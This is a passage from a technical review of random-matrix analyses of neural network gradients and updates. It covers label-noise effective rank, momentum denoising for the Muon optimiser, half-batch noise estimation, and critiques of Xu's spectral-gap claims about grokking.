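Many gradient matrices also have an outlier with a simpler cause, the mean gradient. If each example's gradient is a shared average μ plus independent noise with covariance Σ, the uncentred gradient matrix is on average Σ + μμᵀ. The mean gradient is therefore a spike that adds variance ‖μ‖² in its own direction. It produces an outlier if ‖μ‖² exceeds σ²√γ, where σ² is the noise variance of one parameter.

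This threshold is very low when there are far more parameters than examples. *Spectral Lens* used 512 sequences and up to about 590,000 parameters. If the noise were white, the mean gradient would produce an outlier once its squared length exceeded about 1/17,000 of the squared length of one sequence's noise. Averaging 512 gradients reduces the squared noise to 1/512, so the mean gradient could produce an outlier even if noise made up 97 percent of the batch average's squared length. Real gradient noise is concentrated in fewer directions, which raises the threshold, but the mean gradient will usually stand out while the network is still learning quickly.

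This outlier is real, but it only shows that the mean gradient isn't zero, which the falling loss already showed. Subtracting the mean gradient removes the outlier but leaves the differences between class means, so a researcher looking for finer patterns should also subtract each class's mean.

### Effective rank under label noise

*Fisher Rank Inflation* uses centred gradients to study how networks memorise wrong labels. Its main experiments trained image classifiers on 20,000 images, with some labels replaced by random wrong ones. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), they computed the last layer's gradient for 2,048 or 4,096 of the images. The effective rank of these gradients rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, then fell once it had memorised them. For ResNet18, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the peak effective rank increased with the share of wrong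 labels.

| Wrong labels | Peak effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 62.7 |
| 30% | 70.4 |
| 40% | 79.0 |
| 50% | 87.9 |
| 60% | 97.1 |

Centring made little difference to this result. In a separate set of five runs with 50 percent wrong labels, the peak was 86.0 with centring and 85.3 without, so the mean gradient was probably a small part of the total by then.

Mislabelled images accounted for most of the rise. At the peak, they made up 95 percent of the 100 images whose deletion lowered ResNet18's effective rank most, although only half of all images had wrong labels. When the wrong labels came from human error, mislabelled images made up 94 percent of the top 100 and 40 percent of all images. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where they made up 69 percent of the top 100. Correctly labelled images with a high loss almost never reached the top 100, so the difficulty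 of the images doesn't explain the result. The loss was still a better detector of wrong labels. In one run of a small convolutional network, it ranked a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 84 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the change in effective rank.

The study reports no random matrix or shuffled null. White noise would be a poor null because it would give an effective rank of about 2,700 in a table of this shape. The observed values are also far below the number of images, so sampling bias should be small.

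For a more useful null, the researcher could keep the network at each checkpoint, give the mislabelled images new wrong labels that it had never trained on, and recompute the gradients. If the effective rank followed the same curve as with the original wrong labels, memorisation would not be needed to explain the curve. Random labels scatter gradients over many weak directions, which could raise the effective rank even in a network that had memorised nothing. *Fisher Rank Inflation* proves that adding variance in a direction raises the effective rank if that direction's share of the total is below 1 divided by the effective rank. When the effective rank is 86, that includes every direction with less than about 1.2 percent of the variance.

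The later fall in effective rank could simply come from the lengths of the gradients. As the network fits its training images, most of their gradients shrink. If 100 images account for nearly all the remaining squared length, the effective rank cannot be much above 100. Replacing each gradient with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the curve comes from lengths alone.

The timing of the rise in effective rank is also of limited use. In the experiments with different shares of wrong labels, the rise began an average of 28 to 43 epochs before test accuracy had dropped by three percentage points. But the study defines the start of the rise as the point where it reaches 20 percent of its eventual maximum, which is unknown during training. For the vision transformer, the average lead ranged from −7 to 22 epochs, depending on the thresholds.

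### Momentum and the noise in one gradient

The gradient of a weight matrix with m rows and n columns is itself an m × n matrix, even after averaging over a batch. Its rows and columns correspond to the layer's outputs and inputs, so its singular values describe patterns across the layer instead of across examples. If the matrix contained only independent noise with standard deviation s, its largest singular value would be near

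s(√m + √n),

which is the Marchenko–Pastur edge written for singular values.

Noise in these matrices matters for Muon, an optimiser used to train language models. Muon averages recent gradients with momentum, then orthogonalises the result by setting all its singular values to 1. A direction that contains mostly noise then influences the update as much as a strong one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, asked why the averaging has to come first. They model each gradient Gₜ as a signal with a few fixed directions plus noise that is uncorrelated from step to step. The momentum matrix is

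Mₜ = βMₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)Gₜ,

and it averages over roughly T = 1/(1 − β) steps. For β = 0.95, T is 20. The noise variance falls by a factor of 2T − 1, or 39, so its standard deviation falls to 16 percent, while a steady signal keeps its size. A signal that changes sign every few steps would average out like noise, so their theorem assumes that this doesn't happen.

Let η be an upper limit on the average squared length of the noise in one gradient. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 1/√(2T − 1), all singular values beyond those of the signal are at most

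√η/(2T − 1)^(1/4).

For β = 0.95, the noise singular values are below 40 percent of √η with a probability of at least 84 percent. The result holds for noise of almost any shape, but the bound is loose. For white noise in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the random matrix formula gives a largest noise singular value of about 1 percent of √η.

Orthogonalising before averaging removes the difference in size between signal and noise. Li and colleagues prove that averaging for long enough and then orthogonalising recovers more of the signal than orthogonalising first or not averaging at all. Averaging first also gave the lowest validation loss in training runs with NanoGPT (a small language model) and a 350-million-parameter LLaMA model.

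Li and colleagues' measurements of real gradients are weaker evidence. They judge how well each method recovers the signal by comparing its output with the average of all the gradients in a buffer. The momentum matrix comes from the same buffer, so it shares noise with that average. In the version that follows live training, the buffer holds 50 gradients. If these were pure noise, the momentum matrix with β = 0.95 would have a cosine of about 0.82 with the average, compared with 0.14 for the latest gradient alone. Averaging first would therefore appear to recover the signal best even if there were no signal. Computing the reference average from separate batches would avoid this problem. The problem does not affect the theorems or the validation losses.

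### Estimating noise from two half-batches

The edge formula requires an estimate of s, which Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) obtain in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* by splitting each batch in two. For one weight matrix, the method works as follows.

1. Divide the batch randomly into two equal halves and compute the average gradient of each, G₁ and G₂, with the same model parameters.
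2. Use (G₁ + G₂)/2 as the batch gradient, as usual.
3. Compute Z = (G₁ − G₂)/2. Both halves have the same expected gradient, so the signal cancels and only noise remains.
4. Average the squared entries of Z to estimate s². Each half has twice the noise variance of the full batch, so half their difference has the same noise variance as the full batch.
5. Smooth the estimate over recent steps, correcting it if the optimiser has scaled the gradient down to limit its length.
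6. Multiply s by a factor for momentum, and then by √m + √n to get the edge.

Muon usually uses Nesterov momentum, which gives the latest gradient extra weight. At β = 0.95, the factor is about 0.174 after many steps, compared with 0.16 for ordinary momentum. For a 512 × 512 matrix with s = 1, the edge falls from 45.3 for one batch gradient to 7.9 for the momentum matrix.

The estimate of s² works whether or not the noise variances are equal, but the edge formula assumes they are. Chaitanya and colleagues therefore treat the edge as an approximate guide and warn against simply discarding the directions below it.

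A researcher could use Z as a null to avoid assuming equal variances. Z has the same noise covariance as the batch gradient, so its largest singular value reflects any unequal variances. Passing successive Zs through the same momentum formula would give a noise-only version of the momentum matrix. If the batch consists of many smaller batches, the researcher can also flip the signs of a random half of their gradients, then average them all. Each choice of signs gives another null matrix, much like the sign flips used for components in PCA.

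### Signal below the edge

Chaitanya and colleagues applied their edge to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, during further training on mathematics, computer code and Arabic Wikipedia. At four checkpoints in each run, they examined 24 weight matrices with 12,288 singular directions in total. Between 94 and 97 percent of the directions were below the edge.

They then tested whether the directions below the edge contained any signal by comparing them with a reference gradient from 16 separate batches. In the momentum matrices, the average direction above the edge was 19 to 87 times as strongly aligned with the reference as the average direction below it. But so many directions lay below the edge that together they contributed 10 to 64 percent of the total alignment. Their combined alignment was positive for every matrix at every checkpoint. Noise in the training batch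 is independent of noise in the reference batches, so pure noise would have made many of these sums negative. The bulk therefore contained signal, spread over directions that were individually too weak to detect.

This led to an optimiser, BulkBoost, that gives directions below the edge four times as much weight as those above it. Chaitanya and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and six sets of text. BulkBoost ended with a lower loss than Muon in 24 of them, by an average of 0.077 percent of the starting loss. A simpler version did not use the noise estimate and treated the top 5 percent of directions as above the edge. It beat Muon in 23 combinations, by an average of 0.073 percent. Placing the boundary at the noise edge therefore had little advantage over a fixed percentage, though it removed the need to search for a good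 percentage.

Knowing that a direction exceeds the noise also doesn't determine how much weight it should get. Chaitanya and colleagues tested six cases, and in all of them a linear prediction made from gradients before the update favoured less weight on the bulk. When they made the update, however, moderately increasing the bulk's weight gave a lower loss in five of the six.

### Rolling windows of parameter updates

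Two papers by Xu from March 2026 look for structure in successive changes to all the parameters, instead of in one layer's gradient. For the first, Xu trained a language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with four random seeds and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. Each update is the change from one checkpoint to the next, and a typical window holds W = 10 updates, or 2,000 training steps. A plain random walk would give nearly equal singular values for these updates, instead of the waves usually seen when positions are analysed.

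Xu divides each singular value by the next and places the boundary between signal and noise at the largest ratio. On TinyStories, the largest ratio was usually the second singular value divided by the third, with a peak of about 1.75. The ratio rose while the model was learning quickly, stayed high for a while, and fell to near 1 around step 7,500.

The rule always gives a boundary, even in pure noise, so the size of the ratio matters. White noise is clearly the wrong null for judging the ratio of 1.75, because the eigenvalues that Xu classed as noise varied hundreds of times more than they would in white noise. Against that null, 1.75 would be extraordinary, since with 163 million parameters all ten singular values would be equal to within about 0.1 percent.

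Unequal update lengths can also produce a gap. If ten updates are at right angles to each other, their singular values are their lengths. A change in the learning rate, which controls step size, therefore changes the ratios between them even if no two updates share a direction. This could explain a small gap like the one of about 1.12 that Xu found in GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It is less likely to explain a gap of 1.75 that persists across many windows, so the TinyStories updates probably did share some directions.

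The same issue affects the GPT-2 experiment, which switched from one collection of web text to another at step 17,800. The spectrum changed within a few hundred steps, and Xu interprets this as detecting the new data. But the learning rate schedule changed at the same point, from a gradual decline to a constant 0.00003. Making each change in a separate run would distinguish their effects.

The choice of boundary for GPT-2 is another weakness. The largest-ratio rule placed it after the first or second singular value, depending on the stage of training. Xu instead placed it after the third, because the third ratio had the strongest correlation with validation loss, at 0.87. The fourth ratio's correlation was 0.86, so there was little reason to prefer one over the other. Because Xu used the loss in choosing the ratio, the correlation between them is weak evidence that the ratio measures learning.

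### Is the noise negligible?

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, interprets the gap differently. In this second paper, all ten singular values are signal, noise is negligible, and the gap separates strong signals from weaker ones. The argument compares the smallest singular value with a detection threshold,

d = ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4),

where ν is the noise standard deviation of one parameter's update. The paper puts d between about 0.2 and 1.5 and the smallest observed singular values between about 12 and 80. It reports ratios between them of 9 to 300, and concludes that every singular value is far above the noise.

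That conclusion doesn't follow, because d is the strength that a true pattern needs to be detectable. An observed singular value also contains noise. With far more parameters than updates, pure noise has a squared length of about pν² in each update, so all its singular values are close to ν√p. Dividing by d gives

ν√p/d = (p/(W − 1))^(1/4).

For p = 1.6 × 10⁸ and W = 10, this is about 65, so pure noise would pass Xu's test by a factor of 65, well within the reported range. Thresholds of 0.2 to 1.5 correspond to pure-noise singular values of about 13 to 97, almost the same range as the smallest observed singular values. Confusing true and sample values is especially serious here because γ is 16 million.

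The numerical value of d also seems wrong. The paper takes ν = η/√(Bp), where η now stands for the learning rate and B is the batch size. With the stated inputs of η = 0.001, B = 20, p = 1.6 × 10⁸ and W = 10, the threshold is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, but the paper gives 1.3.

The argument fails even with the smaller number, because the formula for ν poorly describes AdamW, the optimiser in these runs. AdamW divides each parameter's averaged gradient by its recent typical size, so a parameter whose gradient is mostly noise takes steps that are a substantial fraction of η, far larger than η/√(Bp). Over the 200 steps between checkpoints, these random steps add up to about η√200 per parameter. For TinyStories at the full learning rate, the total length would be about 180. The real figure is probably lower, because many parameters rarely receive a gradient, but noise could easily account for singular values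 between 12 and 80.

GPT-2 may be different, because at its fine-tuning learning rate the same calculation gives a noise length of about 5, while the smallest singular value in the paper is about 24. Noise may therefore be a minor part of its fine-tuning updates, but a detection threshold isn't enough to establish that.

Adapting the half-batch method would measure the noise in an update directly. The researcher starts two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state, and trains both for 200 steps on different random batches. The difference between their updates, divided by √2, has about the same noise as one update and no shared signal. Its length can replace ν√p without any assumption about AdamW. Repeating this at every checkpoint in a window would give two versions of each update. The inner products between the first version of one update and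 the second version of another would give a Gram matrix to which noise contributes nothing on average.

### Gap changes before grokking

Xu's second paper also reports that changes in the gap came before grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and in 1 of 24 without it. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which often helps a network generalise. The runs covered six families of models with between 150,000 and 124 million parameters.

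This association could hold even if some of the singular values are noise, because a change in the gap can be a useful warning whatever causes it. But weight decay may cause both the change in the gap and grokking. It adds nearly the same vector, a small negative multiple of the parameters, to every update in a window, and this shared vector directly changes the singular values. With the TinyStories settings, weight decay alone would shrink the parameters by almost 10 percent between checkpoints. Since weight decay also encourages grokking, comparing runs with and without it cannot show whether the gap follows grokking or weight decay.

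The following controls would help to separate them.

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Weight decay with shuffled labels, so that the network can only memorise | Whether the gap changes when grokking is impossible |
| Grokking without weight decay, using another method that encourages generalisation | Whether the gap still changes first |
| The original runs, with the weight-decay term subtracted from each update | Whether weight decay produces the gap directly |
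| The original runs, with the same detection rule applied at random times | How often the gap changes when no grokking follows |

False alarms matter because grokking can take thousands of steps, which leaves time for some change in the gap to occur first. If a rule had a 95 percent chance of finding a change before any given time, it would have a 29 percent chance of succeeding in all 24 runs by luck. If it had a 50 percent chance in each run, its chance of succeeding in all 24 would be about 1 in 17 million. A fair test would fix the window length, the size of the change and the maximum warning time before looking at the runs.

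It should also compare the gap with simpler measurements, such as the length of the average update. For two of the four seeds in Xu's TinyStories runs, that length correlated more strongly with validation loss than the gap did.
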